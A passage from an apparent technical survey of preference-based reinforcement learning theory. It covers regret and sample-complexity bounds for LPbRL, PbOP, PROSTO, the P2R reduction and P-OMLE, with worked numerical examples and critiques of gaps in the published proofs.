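The proof replaces the true transitions with the estimated ones one step at a time. Each replacement changes only how the agent draws the next state after some pair (s, a). The resulting error is the difference between a true average over next states and the average over the N(s, a) next states that the agent has observed there. A concentration inequality bounds this by

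c(s, a) = min(2η, 4η√(L/N(s, a))), with L = H log(SA) + log(6 log N(s, a)/δ)

The bonus is 2η for a pair the agent has never visited. Let C(π) be the expected sum of these bonuses over the first H − 1 steps of an episode. The agent takes the expectation under its estimated transitions, so it can compute C(π) from its own data.

The H log(SA) term comes from allowing non-additive rewards. The value of what happens after step h can then depend on the steps before it, so the bound must hold for up to (SA)^H histories at once. With additive rewards, the history affects the value of the remaining steps only through the state it leads to, so the term is unnecessary.

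LPbRL uses the bonus in three places:

- When it decides whether to keep π, it adds C(π) + C(π′) to the uncertainty in the comparison with each π′. A policy can now survive because the agent does not know where it leads.
- When it chooses a pair, it maximises γu(π₁, π₂) + 2C(π₁) + 2C(π₂), which sends the agent to unfamiliar actions.
- It enlarges γ by about twice the square root of the sum of all past squared bonuses. The agent now builds M̄ from estimated expected features, and the larger radius covers the errors in them.

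In the example, B = 1 and W = 4, and LPbRL sets η = 2WB = 8 when it chooses a pair. With δ = 0.1, the risky action keeps the maximum bonus of 16 for its first 35 visits, by which time there is an 83% chance that the agent has reached state 3. The bonus falls below 0.2, the size of the possible loss, only after about 260,000 visits, so the guarantee is far more conservative than this example requires.

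### Theorem 2: regret with unknown transitions

The same argument as before now bounds the regret by

2γ√(2dT log(1 + TB/d)) + 4Σₜ [C(π₁) + C(π₂)]

If the agent visits a state-action pair N times, the sum of its bonuses there is proportional to 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N, which is at most 2√N. With SA pairs and about TH visits in total, the sum over all pairs is at most of order √(SATH). Moving from estimated to true transitions, for all policies at once, multiplies this bound by about H√(H + S), so the sum of bonuses is at most of order H^(3/2)√((H + S)SAT).

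The squared bonuses inside γ are proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which grows only logarithmically. They add about H^(3/2)√((H + S)SA) to γ. But γ multiplies √(dT), so this contribution exceeds the direct sum of bonuses by a factor of √d. The result is Theorem 2, which holds for all T simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 15δ:

Regret(T) = Õ(κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2)S√(AdT))

The table shows each term for S = 10, A = 2, H = 5, d = 20 and BW = 1, without constants and logarithms. With BW = 1, the rewards of two trajectories differ by at most 2, so κ is about 9.5.

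| Term | What it pays for | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| κd√T | Learning the weights from comparisons | 190√T |
| H²√(SAdT) | Transition errors, from the part of the logarithmic factor proportional to H | 500√T |
| H^(3/2)S√(AdT) | Transition errors, from the part proportional to S | 707√T |

By this formula, reaching an average loss of 0.1 takes about 3.6 million rounds with only the first term and about 195 million with all three, so unknown transitions raise the number by a factor of 54.

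As the reward range widens, comparisons contribute a larger share of the bound relative to transitions. Theorem 2 treats B and W as constants, but the detailed version multiplies both transition terms by BW. These terms grow in proportion to the reward range, while κ grows exponentially. In the example, comparisons and transitions contribute about equally when the rewards of two trajectories can differ by 5, and comparisons contribute more when the difference can be larger.

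The abstract states a smaller bound, (√d + H² + S)√(dT) + √(SATH), but the proof supports the larger one. The abstract's bound leaves out κ and has fewer factors of S and A in the transition terms. In the example, it gives 187√T instead of 1,397√T.

### Computation and gaps in the bounds

LPbRL has no known efficient implementation in general. Its rule for keeping policies compares every history-dependent policy with every other one. With additive features, policies don't need memory, but choosing the most uncertain pair is still difficult. The uncertainty is a convex function of the policies' expected features, and Efroni and colleagues point out that maximising a convex function is NP-hard in general. Dynamic programming does not help because the uncertainty of a whole trajectory is not a sum over steps. Even the correction that brings ŵ within length W can be intractable, as Chatterji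 and colleagues note about earlier work on logistic bandits. Pacchiano and colleagues report no experiments.

The two earlier papers give ways to avoid the search, but with weaker guarantees. Efroni and colleagues add random noise to the estimated rewards and a bonus for unfamiliar transitions, then solve an ordinary planning problem. This raises their bound by a factor of √(SA) when the transitions are known. Wu and Sun later used random exploration with comparisons in linear MDPs. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient version of their algorithm for additive features, but it requires an environment where the agent can explore every feature direction, and its regret grows as T^(2/3).

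The proof of Theorem 2 also has a gap. It requires the transition bonus to be valid for all policies at once, but it counts only the A^S deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone (1,024 in the example), while LPbRL searches over history-dependent policies. The gap looks repairable, because Chatterji and colleagues have a version of the bonus that holds for every policy. Their version has an extra term in L proportional to S, which the final bound already accounts for.

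κ multiplies the main reward term in both theorems, and its published definition is too small. Pacchiano and colleagues take the largest value of 1/σ′ over differences up to BW, but two trajectories with features of length B can differ by 2BW. With BW = 5, this raises κ from 150 to about 22,000. Ben Yahmed and colleagues' bandit result, where κ affects only a lower-order term, suggests that a better analysis could reduce this cost.

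The transition terms are probably too large as well. They exceed the corresponding terms for labels by a factor of √(Hd), and the √d appears only because transition errors enter the radius γ. Chatterji and colleagues avoid this by computing the reward uncertainty for each trajectory and capping it before averaging over the estimated transitions. Doing the same for pairs of trajectories would put the transition errors in a separate sum and should remove the √d.

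Lower bounds for linear bandits show that regret of order d√T is unavoidable, so the dependence on d and T in Theorem 1 is nearly optimal. No matching lower bound exists for the terms that Theorem 2 adds, and Pacchiano and colleagues leave the limits of performance open. The factor of 54 therefore compares two upper bounds, and learning the transitions may increase regret by much less. Even with numerical scores, Efroni and colleagues do not know whether the extra √S in their bound for unknown transitions is necessary.

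## General function classes: PbOP and kernel methods

LPbRL's regret bound grows with the number of states when the transitions are unknown, so it gives no useful guarantee when states rarely repeat. Chen and colleagues' Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP) replaces the table of states with a class of candidate transition models and a class of candidate preference functions. The agent knows both classes but not which member of each is correct. A preference function f(τ₁, τ₂) gives the probability that the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂. The values f(τ₁, τ₂) and f(τ₂, τ₁) must add up to 1, but f does not have to come from a hidden reward.

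Wang and colleagues point out that without a hidden reward, there may be no optimal policy in the usual sense. PbOP is therefore designed to keep preference regret low against a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time (a von Neumann winner, if policies can randomize). This regret is summed over the two policies of each round.

### How PbOP works

In each round, the agent does the following:

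1. It fits a preference function f̂ by least squares, minimising Σ(f(τ₁, τ₂) − o)² over past comparisons, where o is 1 if the judge preferred τ₁ and 0 otherwise. It keeps every f whose squared differences from f̂ on past pairs add up to at most a radius β.
2. It fits a transition model by least squares and keeps a set of plausible models in the same way.
3. It computes two bonuses. The preference bonus b_F(τ₁, τ₂) is the largest disagreement about this pair between two functions it has kept. The transition bonus b_P(τ) adds up, over the steps of τ, the largest disagreement between two models it has kept.
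4. As in LPbRL, it keeps the policies that could still be the best and compares the most uncertain pair. To stay, a policy's estimated probability of beating each other policy, plus the expected bonuses, must be at least ½. The most uncertain pair is the one with the largest expected bonuses.

PbOP differs from LPbRL mainly in how it learns transitions. Some model-based algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning fit their models to predict the estimated value of the next state. PbOP cannot estimate this value because it receives no rewards, so it predicts whichever function of the next state the plausible models' predictions differ most on.

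For example, suppose one model gives three possible next states probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Among functions with values between 0 and 1, the models disagree most about the expected value of one that is 1 on the first state and 0 on the third. Their predictions differ by 0.2, which is the bonus for this step if no other plausible models disagree more. The agent then records this function's value at the state it reaches, which helps it decide between the two models.

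### The regret bound

The radius β depends on the covering number of the class, which is the smallest number of functions needed to have one within a given distance of every member, at every input. PbOP uses a distance of 1/T. Write N_P and N_F for the covering numbers of the transition and preference classes, and E_P and E_F for their eluder dimensions. Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

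Preference regret(T) = Õ(√(E_P · HT · log(N_P/δ)) + √(E_F · T · log(N_F/δ)))

As with LPbRL, the best policy is among those the agent has kept, so the combined loss of the two chosen policies is at most a constant times their expected bonuses. By the definition of the eluder dimension, the preference bonus can exceed α in at most about 4βE_F/α² rounds, so the n-th largest bonus is at most about 2√(βE_F/n). Summing over T rounds gives about 4√(βE_F T). Since β is of order log(N_F/δ), this matches the second term of the theorem up to a logarithm of T. The same argument, applied to the 2TH steps of all episodes, gives the first term.

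Neither term contains the number of states. In the linear case, the transition model is a linear mixture, P(s′|s, a) = ψ(s, a, s′)·θ, with known features ψ and d_P unknown weights θ. For example, the environment could be a mixture of d_P known simulators in unknown proportions. If the preference function is also linear, with d_F weights, each eluder dimension and each log covering number is proportional to the number of weights, up to logarithms. The bound becomes

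Õ(d_P√(HT) + d_F√T)

A transition table for S states and A actions is a special case with d_P = S²A, so 10 states and 2 actions require 200 weights. With d features and a logistic link, the eluder dimension has an extra factor of κ², which makes the preference term κd√T, as in LPbRL.

One step of the published proof appears to need repair, because it replaces expected bonuses under the estimated transitions with the bonuses of observed trajectories, which come from the true transitions. The transition bonuses of an episode can add up to H, so a direct correction multiplies the first term by a factor of order H. The agent can probably avoid this factor by working backwards through the episode and capping the accumulated transition error at 1 after each step, since an error in a probability cannot exceed 1.

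### A lower bound from episode labels

To find out how much of this regret is unavoidable, Chen and colleagues use the problem with one success label per episode, now with any success probability g(τ). An agent facing this problem can use any algorithm for comparisons:

1. It asks the algorithm for two policies and runs each for one episode.
2. If exactly one episode succeeds, it reports that trajectory as the winner.
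3. If both succeed or both fail, it picks the winner with a fair coin.

Write g₁ and g₂ for the success probabilities of the two trajectories. The algorithm sees the first one win with probability

g₁(1 − g₂) + ½[g₁g₂ + (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)] = ½ + (g₁ − g₂)/2

This is a linear link with g as the hidden reward, so the formula also holds for policies, with their average success probabilities in place of g₁ and g₂. A policy's loss in success probability is therefore exactly twice its preference loss, and the label regret over K = 2T episodes is twice the preference regret over T rounds. Any lower bound for labels thus also applies to comparisons, up to a constant. The construction supports this conclusion, which is stronger than the paper's Proposition 4.4, which claims only that polynomial regret for comparisons gives polynomial regret for labels.

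The lower bound for labels combines two hard problems:

- **Learning the transitions.** Let g(τ) be the sum of the rewards in an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, scaled so that the total is at most 1. An agent that observes these rewards could generate the label itself, so learning from labels cannot be easier. An earlier result by Zhou and colleagues gives a lower bound of order d_P√(H³K) when the total reward can reach H and the transitions can differ from step to step. With a total of at most 1 and the same transitions at every step, Chen and colleagues reduce this to d_P√K.
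- **Learning the preferences.** Treat each trajectory as one option in a linear bandit with d_G features. The known lower bound for linear bandits is of order d_G√K.

With labels, any algorithm has regret at least of order max(d_P, d_G)√K on at least one of these problems. The maximum is at least half the sum, so the regret is at least of order (d_P + d_G)√K. For comparisons, this gives a lower bound of order (d_P + d_F)√T.

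| What the agent learns | Upper bound | Lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | d_P√(HT) | d_P√T | √H |
| Preferences | d_F√T | d_F√T | none |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. With 20 weights in each model and H = 100, the upper bound is 220√T and the lower bound is 40√T. The number of rounds needed to reach a given average loss could therefore differ by a factor of about 30 between the two bounds. Chen and colleagues suspect that the upper bound is too large and that variance-based concentration inequalities could reduce it.

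They also adapt PbOP to labels and obtain a regret bound of the same form. In this linear setting, learning from comparisons is therefore harder than learning from labels by at most a factor of √H, up to logarithms. The lower bound does not show whether the factor κ is necessary for the logistic link, because the hard problems used to prove it have a linear link with κ = 2.

### Comparing more than two trajectories

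If running a robot takes a lot of effort and judging its behaviour takes little, the agent can show the judge n trajectories per round and ask for a comparison of every pair. Chen and colleagues extend PbOP to this setting. For a fixed number of episodes, larger groups reduce the preference term but leave the transition term unchanged. For example, 100 trajectories require 50 comparisons when shown in pairs and 450 when shown in groups of ten. This nine-fold increase reduces the preference term by a factor of only √5, about 2.2.

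Adding judges does not shrink the transition term either. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, several judges compare the same two trajectories, so their extra answers contain no new information about the transitions.

### Kernel-based environments

Linear models require choosing a finite list of features. Pavlovic and colleagues instead use a kernel, a function k(z, z′) that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. A kernel corresponds to a list of features φ(z), usually infinite, such that k(z, z′) = φ(z)·φ(z′). They assume that the reward of each step is φ(z)·θ and that the probability of moving to s′ at step h is φ(z)·Ψ_h(s′), where the unknown θ and Ψ_h(s′) have length at most 1. The probability that the judge prefers one trajectory to another is a logistic function of the difference between their total rewards.

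With infinitely many features, the agent can learn only if most of them matter little. Assumption 2.2 requires the kernel's jth eigenvalue, which measures how much the jth feature contributes, to shrink at least as fast as 1/jᵖ for some p > 1. It also requires the eigenfunctions to be bounded. For the widely used Matérn kernels, p = 1 + 2ν/m, where ν measures smoothness and m is the number of coordinates needed to describe a state and an action. The eigenvalues therefore shrink faster when functions are smoother and more slowly when there are more coordinates.

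The PROSTO algorithm estimates the reward function from past comparisons by regularized logistic regression. It then draws two independent random functions from a Gaussian process, with more variation where past comparisons give little information, and adds each to the reward estimate to produce one reward per policy. For each reward, it estimates the value of every action, working backwards from the last step. It predicts the value of the next state from past transitions and adds a bonus for uncertainty about the transitions. Each policy takes the action with the highest estimated value under its own reward.

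The agent explores the reward by drawing a random reward function, because a bonus for uncertainty about a whole trajectory would require knowing the trajectory in advance. The random function assigns a number to each step, so ordinary planning still works. Each draw makes the agent sufficiently optimistic with probability at least 8%, and the proof shows that this happens often enough to control regret in the other rounds.

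### How the regret rate depends on the kernel

Theorem 4.1 of Pavlovic and colleagues bounds the regret, measured in hidden reward and averaged over the two policies, by

Õ(κ · max(H^2.5 · T^(1−a), H³ · T^(1−b)))

where a = (p − 1)²/(2p(p + 1)) and b = (p − 1)/(2(p + 1)). Since a is smaller than b, the first term is eventually the larger one. Its exponent is below 1 for every p > 1, so the average regret always goes to zero. For very smooth kernels, the exponent approaches ½, but for rough kernels or many coordinates it approaches 1. With ν = 2.5, the rates are:

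| Coordinates | p | Regret grows as | Increase in rounds that halves the average regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | T^0.70 | 10 times |
| 3 | 2.67 | T^0.86 | 130 times |
| 10 | 1.5 | T^0.97 | 1 billion times |

A √T bound would require four times as many rounds. The table also leaves out κ, which is exponential in H here.

The slow rate comes from covering numbers. The agent predicts next-state values that it estimated from the same data, so its confidence bounds must hold for every value function it might have produced. In a linear model, the log covering number at distance ε grows only as log(1/ε), so ε can be very small. In the kernel bound, it grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(2/(p−1)). At PbOP's distance of 1/T, this is at least T when p ≤ 3, which would make a bound like PbOP's useless. PROSTO uses a larger ε, of order T^(−b), and regularizes more strongly as T grows. This keeps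 the confidence sets small but makes the estimates less precise.

Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better rate is possible. The known method for achieving optimal rates in kernel bandits divides the space into small regions and learns each one separately. This does not work with trajectory comparisons, because transitions are random and the agent cannot choose in advance which regions a trajectory will visit.

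### Running time

PbOP can learn from a limited amount of data, but it has no practical implementation. It needs the same search over history-dependent policies as LPbRL, and it must also search both function classes for the largest disagreements. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is computationally inefficient and report no experiments.

PROSTO avoids the search over policies, and its running time is polynomial in T. Pavlovic and colleagues believe it is the first algorithm for this setting to combine polynomial running time with sublinear regret for all Matérn kernels. But the version they analyse evaluates the random reward on a grid of about T^(2m) points, and each draw takes about T^(6m) operations, or more if ν is below 1. With m = 3 coordinates and T = 100 rounds, this is about 10³⁶ operations.

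They also ran PROSTO in a simulated environment with two state coordinates and one action coordinate, presumably on a much coarser grid. With two standard test functions as rewards, average regret fell toward zero and total regret stayed below the predicted power of T. They did not compare PROSTO with other algorithms, so the experiment shows that the method can run and learn in a small problem but not how efficiently it uses comparisons.

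## Reduction to ordinary reinforcement learning: the P2R interface

LPbRL and PbOP each needed its own analysis of exploration, although theorists had already solved much of that problem for agents that observe rewards. Wang and colleagues reuse those solutions. Their Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R) sits between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, called the base algorithm, and the judge. Whenever the base algorithm needs a trajectory's reward, P2R supplies a number computed from the judge's comparisons.

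### The bandit reduction

Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, had made a similar reduction for bandits. Their options have hidden rewards between 0 and 1, and the judge prefers an option worth v to one worth u with probability (1 + v − u)/2, a linear link. Their Doubler algorithm draws the left option from a fixed distribution and lets an ordinary bandit algorithm choose the right one. The bandit algorithm receives 1 if its option wins and 0 if it loses. If the left options are worth 0.5 on average, a right option worth 0.8 wins 65% of the time and one worth 0.2 wins 35%. The bandit algorithm therefore faces an ordinary bandit problem with all differences in reward halved.

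The left option causes regret too, so Doubler has to improve it. Doubler runs in epochs of 2, 4, 8, ... rounds. In each epoch, it draws the left options from those the bandit algorithm played in the previous epoch. If the bandit algorithm has regret of order √T, so does Doubler. If it has regret of order log T, Doubler's is of order log²T, because Doubler restarts it about log T times.

A second algorithm, MultiSBM, removes the extra logarithm by running a separate copy of the bandit algorithm for each possible left option. The left option in each round is the right option from the previous round, and Wu and Sun later used the same method for policies. Ailon and colleagues also tried running two copies against each other, a method they call Sparring. It had the lowest regret in their experiments, but they could not prove a bound for it because each copy's feedback depends on the other copy's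 changing choices.

The reduction also works in reverse. An agent that observes rewards can play both options and generate the judge's answer itself, so any algorithm that learns from comparisons can solve the ordinary bandit problem with at most twice the regret. Lower bounds for ordinary bandits therefore apply to comparisons.

Using wins as rewards can fail under a logistic link, as the lottery example showed. P2R avoids this problem by inverting the link for each trajectory.

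### How P2R labels a trajectory

P2R starts with a class of possible reward functions that contains the true one. It runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory, τ₀, as a permanent reference. When the base algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, P2R does the following:

1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the same label.
2. Otherwise, it checks how much the plausible reward functions disagree about r(τ) − r(τ₀). If their values all lie within 2ε₀ of each other, it returns any one of them without asking the judge.
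3. If they disagree by more, it asks the judge to compare τ with τ₀ m times. The label is the difference x between −H and H for which σ(x) is closest to the share of comparisons that τ won.
4. After asking, it discards the reward functions that fit badly. It takes the squared errors of r(τ) − r(τ₀) on all the labels obtained from the judge, and keeps r only if they add up to at most ε₀²/4.

The labels measure reward relative to τ₀, which does not change the best policy.

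Suppose a delivery robot's hidden reward is w₁ for each parcel it delivers plus w₂ for each vase it breaks, and that it does neither in τ₀. Let the link be logistic, with ε₀ = 0.5 and m = 100.

- **The robot delivers one parcel.** P2R knows nothing about w₁, so it asks for 100 comparisons with τ₀. The new trajectory wins 73 of them, and the label is ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99. P2R keeps values of w₁ within 0.25 of this label, from 0.74 to 1.24.
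- **It delivers one parcel by another route.** The plausible rewards now span only 0.5, which is less than 2ε₀ = 1, so the label is free.
- **It delivers three parcels.** The plausible rewards run from 2.22 to 3.72, so P2R asks again.
- **It delivers one parcel and breaks a vase.** No answer so far has given any information about w₂, so P2R has to ask.

A hundred comparisons are too few for this to be reliable. The share of wins has a standard error of 0.044, and dividing by the slope of the logistic curve at 0.99 gives a standard error of 0.23 in the label. More than a quarter of the time, the true w₁ would then lie outside the range that P2R keeps, and P2R never restores a reward function it has discarded. The proof requires an error of at most ε₀/(4√d) for every label, where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class. With ε₀ = 0.1 and d = 2, keeping two standard errors within this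 limit takes about 65,000 comparisons for one trajectory.

The agent can reuse the recorded reference trajectory τ₀ in every comparison, so it doesn't have to run two new episodes to learn only the difference in their rewards. However, a random policy usually produces a poor τ₀. As the agent improves, its trajectories beat τ₀ almost every time, and the comparisons become less informative. Measuring a reward difference close to 0 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 comparisons, while measuring a difference of 5 with the same error takes about 15,000.

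### How much error the base algorithm can tolerate

The base algorithm has to tolerate small errors in P2R's reward labels. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g(ε)-robust if it still finds an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ in the same number of episodes when the reward of every trajectory is wrong by up to g(ε).

Their Lemma B.4 shows that every algorithm for finite states and actions tolerates reward errors of up to ε/(4H) per step if it aims for accuracy ε/2. Over H steps, such errors change the value of any policy by at most ε/4. The best policy may therefore appear up to ε/4 worse than it is, and the learned policy up to ε/4 better. Together with the target accuracy of ε/2, this puts the learned policy's true value at most ε below that of the best policy.

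This argument requires the errors to form a fixed reward function, so P2R always gives the same trajectory the same label. The lemma also assumes that this function is fixed before learning starts, but in P2R a label depends on what the agent visited earlier. The base algorithm's guarantee must therefore hold even when the errors depend on the history. The published proof does not cover this.

Lemma B.3 shows how to make any algorithm robust to small reward errors by replacing each reward r with a random reward of 2H or −2H whose average is r. A small error in r only slightly changes the probability of each outcome. If the algorithm uses C episodes and each error is at most 1/C, the probability of any sequence of rewards changes by a factor of at most e, so the failure probability rises from δ to less than 3δ. But this tolerance is very small. If C is 250,000, the labels must be accurate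 to within 0.000004.

### Theorem 4

Let α be the smallest slope of the link over differences from −H to H, so that κ = 1/α. Theorem 4 states that P2R with a g(ε)-robust base algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ. It uses as many episodes as the base algorithm would use with observed rewards, and the number of comparisons is of order

d²/(α²g(ε)²)

up to logarithms. Here d is the eluder dimension, at scale ε₀ = g(ε)/2, of the reward class after adding every possible constant to its functions.

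The proof shows that P2R queries at most d trajectories, however many the base algorithm generates. With m of order d/(α²ε₀²), again up to logarithms, every label from the judge is accurate to within ε₀/(4√d). The squared errors of the true reward on d such labels sum to at most ε₀²/16, which is below the limit of ε₀²/4, so P2R never discards the true reward.

Suppose P2R queries a new trajectory τ. Two plausible reward functions then disagree on τ by at least 2ε₀, so at least one of them differs from the true reward there by at least ε₀. That function also fits all the earlier labels, and its squared differences from the true reward on the earlier queried trajectories sum to less than ε₀². So τ is independent of those trajectories in the sense used to define the eluder dimension. A sequence of such trajectories has length at most d.

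For all other trajectories, the plausible rewards, including the true one, lie within 2ε₀ of each other. The label assigned without comparisons is therefore wrong by less than 2ε₀ = g(ε), which the base algorithm tolerates. Multiplying d trajectories by m comparisons each gives the theorem's query bound.

Since P2R queries the judge about only d trajectories, training has to pause for answers at most d times. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) also uses the eluder dimension to limit the number of queries, but its agent selects them from a pool of state-action pairs available before learning starts.

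### What the bound amounts to

With d = 10, α = 0.1 and g = 0.01, the formula gives 100/(0.01 × 0.0001) = 10⁸ comparisons, before constants and logarithms. P2R queries only ten trajectories but needs ten million comparisons for each. A person who answered every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 95 years. These inputs are not extreme. Under the logistic link, α = 0.1 means that no two trajectories differ in reward by more than about 2. If they can differ by 5, the number of comparisons rises to 2 × 10¹⁰.

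Even when the number of comparisons does not grow with the number of episodes, it can be larger. With 10 states, 2 actions, H = 5, ε = 0.1, and a judge that compares single steps with rewards between 0 and 1 (so α is about 0.2), the bounds are 250,000 episodes and 26 million comparisons. Halving ε multiplies both by four, because g(ε) shrinks along with ε. For an algorithm made robust by Lemma B.3, g = 1/C, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of episodes.

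For finite states and actions, some of these comparisons are needed only because of how the proof works. P2R can store one label for each of the SA state-action pairs. It then doesn't need the confidence set, so the labels have to be accurate only to g(ε) instead of ε₀/(4√d). This removes a factor of SA and reduces the number of comparisons in the example to about 1.3 million.

The constant in the reward class can also make the bound in Theorem 4 much larger, because that bound contains the square of the eluder dimension. For linear rewards, the constant adds only one dimension. For other classes, Wang and colleagues prove only that it raises the eluder dimension from d to at most order Hd^1.5/ε₀.

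### Results for particular environments

The table applies Theorem 4 to several base algorithms, leaving out logarithms. UCBVI-BF is an optimistic algorithm for finite states and actions. GOLF keeps every Q-function with small Bellman errors on past data and acts on the most optimistic one. Its bound depends on the Bellman eluder dimension D and the number N of candidate Q-functions.

| Environment | Base algorithm | Judge compares | Episodes | Comparisons |
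|---|---|---|---|---|
| S states, A actions | UCBVI-BF | Single steps | H³SA/ε² | H²S²A²/(α²ε²) |
| Bellman eluder dimension D | GOLF | Single steps | DH⁴ log N/ε² | Dd²H²/(α²ε²) |
| Linear MDP with d features | GOLF | Single steps | d²H⁴/ε² | d³H²/(α²ε²) |
| Transition models with eluder dimension d_P | OMLE | Trajectories | H²d_P log N_P/ε² + Hd/ε | d³/(α²ε²) |

GOLF tolerates reward errors of order ε/(H√D), which gives its comparison count. The row for linear MDPs follows from the row above it, since D and log N are both of order d for linear MDPs.

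OMLE (optimistic maximum likelihood estimation) starts with N_P transition models and keeps those that make the observed data nearly as likely as the best-fitting model does. It then plays the policy with the highest value under any remaining model. The table assumes that OMLE explores with one policy per round. OMLE also covers some partially observable environments, provided that the agent's observations eventually reveal enough about the state.

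### Building comparisons into OMLE

Wang and colleagues believe that P2R needs so many comparison queries because it treats the base algorithm as a black box. Their alternative, P-OMLE, modifies OMLE directly. In each round, it chooses the policy with the largest predicted advantage over τ₀ under any plausible reward and transition model. It runs this policy, requests one comparison between the resulting trajectory and τ₀, and keeps the reward functions under which the answers so far have high likelihood. Because it maximises the advantage over τ₀ rather than the value itself, adding a constant to the reward does not change the objective.

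With one exploration policy per round, the number of episodes and the number of comparisons are both of order

H²d_P log N_P/ε² + H²d log N_R/(α²ε²)

where N_R is the number of reward functions in the class. Wang and colleagues describe this as an improvement from cubic to linear dependence on d. But log N_R also grows with d. For linear rewards it is about d, so the reward term is of order H²d², compared with d³ for P2R. With d = 10 and H = 5, that makes 2,500 for P-OMLE and 1,000 for P2R, both divided by α²ε². P-OMLE has the smaller reward term only if d is larger than H², and it also has to pay for the transition term, since it asks a question in every round. Its advantage is that it asks only one question at a time, and that its theorem bounds the regret of the policies it chooses, by order √T.

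### Ranking K trajectories at once

A judge who ranks K trajectories gives more information per question. Wang and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, in which the judge picks the best trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then repeats this with the rest. In this model, disjoint pairs within one ranking behave like independent Bradley-Terry comparisons. P2R can therefore show the judge K/2 copies of τ and K/2 copies of τ₀ and obtain K/2 answers from one ranking. Their Theorem 10 shows that this reduces the number of questions by a factor of min(K, m).

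Wang and colleagues doubt that this would work with people, who are unlikely to judge each pair independently when ranking ten copies of one trajectory against ten copies of another.

### Are comparisons hardly harder than rewards?

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is "not much harder than standard RL in the complexity sense". Theorem 4 supports this for the number of episodes, and later work shows that the change to the algorithm can be small in practice too. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* adapts an algorithm that sees one reward per episode to comparisons by changing only the loss used to fit the reward, and obtains the same sample complexity guarantee. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) notes that SpannerSampling, its exploration algorithm for language models, needs only a different reward estimation step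 to learn from comparisons. The claim is weaker for the number of comparisons, and it depends on conditions that ordinary reinforcement learning does not have.

P2R must know the link function because it inverts it. If τ wins 98% of its comparisons with τ₀, the logistic link gives a reward difference of 3.9, but a linear link with the same slope at zero gives 1.9. More comparisons don't reduce the error from using the wrong link. A judge who never errs doesn't help either, because τ then wins all of its comparisons or none, and P2R labels every trajectory H or −H. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this problem for language models, showing that no algorithm can always select the best model if it sees only which response is better.

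In a direct reply to Wang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues argue that the necessary noise assumptions are mostly impossible to verify. They also doubt that a judge's inconsistency measures the strength of a preference in tasks such as judging reasoning. The first objection is only partly right, because data can contradict a link. For three trajectories, the logistic link determines the third pairwise win rate from the other two, so any other value would rule it out. But passing this test does not show that the logistic link is correct, since both links in Wang and colleagues' Lemma 2 fit the same three win rates.

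Judges may also decline to choose. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the judge answer that two trajectories are equally good or that they are incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer. P2R cannot use the second answer, since it gives each trajectory a single number. Drago and colleagues replace the number with several, one for each objective. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model with reasonable answers in the extreme cases has a convex loss, so fitting the rewards can end in a poor local solution. (For judges whose preferences do not come from any reward, Wang and colleagues reduce the problem to a game between two players instead.)

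Even with the right link, α can be tiny, and for the logistic link it shrinks exponentially with H. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a bound could use the link's slope near the relevant differences instead of α. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) has since proved a bound polynomial in the reward range for the problem of choosing responses to prompts.

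The m repeated answers must also be independent. A person who sees the same two recordings again will probably remember the previous answer and repeat it, so ten million answers would contain little more information than one. Asking different people avoids this, and in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, averaging the answers of M judges reduces the regret from learning the preferences by a factor of √M. But the share of wins then partly reflects disagreement between people. If 73% of them always prefer τ and 27% always prefer τ₀, P2R still computes a difference of 0.99, although this number describes nobody's preferences. P-OMLE asks only once about each new trajectory, so it doesn't need independent repeated answers.

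Theorem 4 covers only the final policy. If P2R keeps a fixed tolerance g, the agent may settle on a policy about g worse than the best, and its regret then grows as gT. To keep regret to about √T, g has to be about 1/√T, and the formula then gives d²T/α² comparisons. With d = 10 and α = 0.1, that is 10,000 comparisons per episode. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) also reduce the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning, and they bound both regret and the quality of the final policy. They object that P2R neither reduces the demand for feedback nor selects its questions actively. P2R does skip questions whose answers it can predict, but it uses whatever trajectories the base algorithm produces rather than looking for informative ones.

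The type of comparison also limits the choice of base algorithm. UCBVI-BF and GOLF need a reward after every step, so P2R can supply them only if the judge compares single steps, which is unnatural for many tasks. In chess, the judge would have to assess the immediate reward of a sacrifice without counting the attack it makes possible. If the judge compares whole trajectories, P2R produces only one number per episode, which can be much harder to learn from than rewards at every step. OMLE can learn from this number, but it has to search over all policies and all plausible models. The Thompson sampling algorithm of Efroni and colleagues is easier to run and learns from episode totals, but its guarantee assumes that these totals are correct on average. P2R's errors can all be in the same direction, so combining the two would require either a new proof of robustness or the conversion in Lemma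 B.3, which needs many more comparisons.

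## Explore first, ask later: REGIME

P2R pauses training to get the judge's answers up to d times, and LPbRL and PbOP pause after every pair of episodes. REGIME, the algorithm in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024), pauses only once. The agent finishes exploring before it asks the judge for any comparisons, so it uses no comparisons to learn the transitions.

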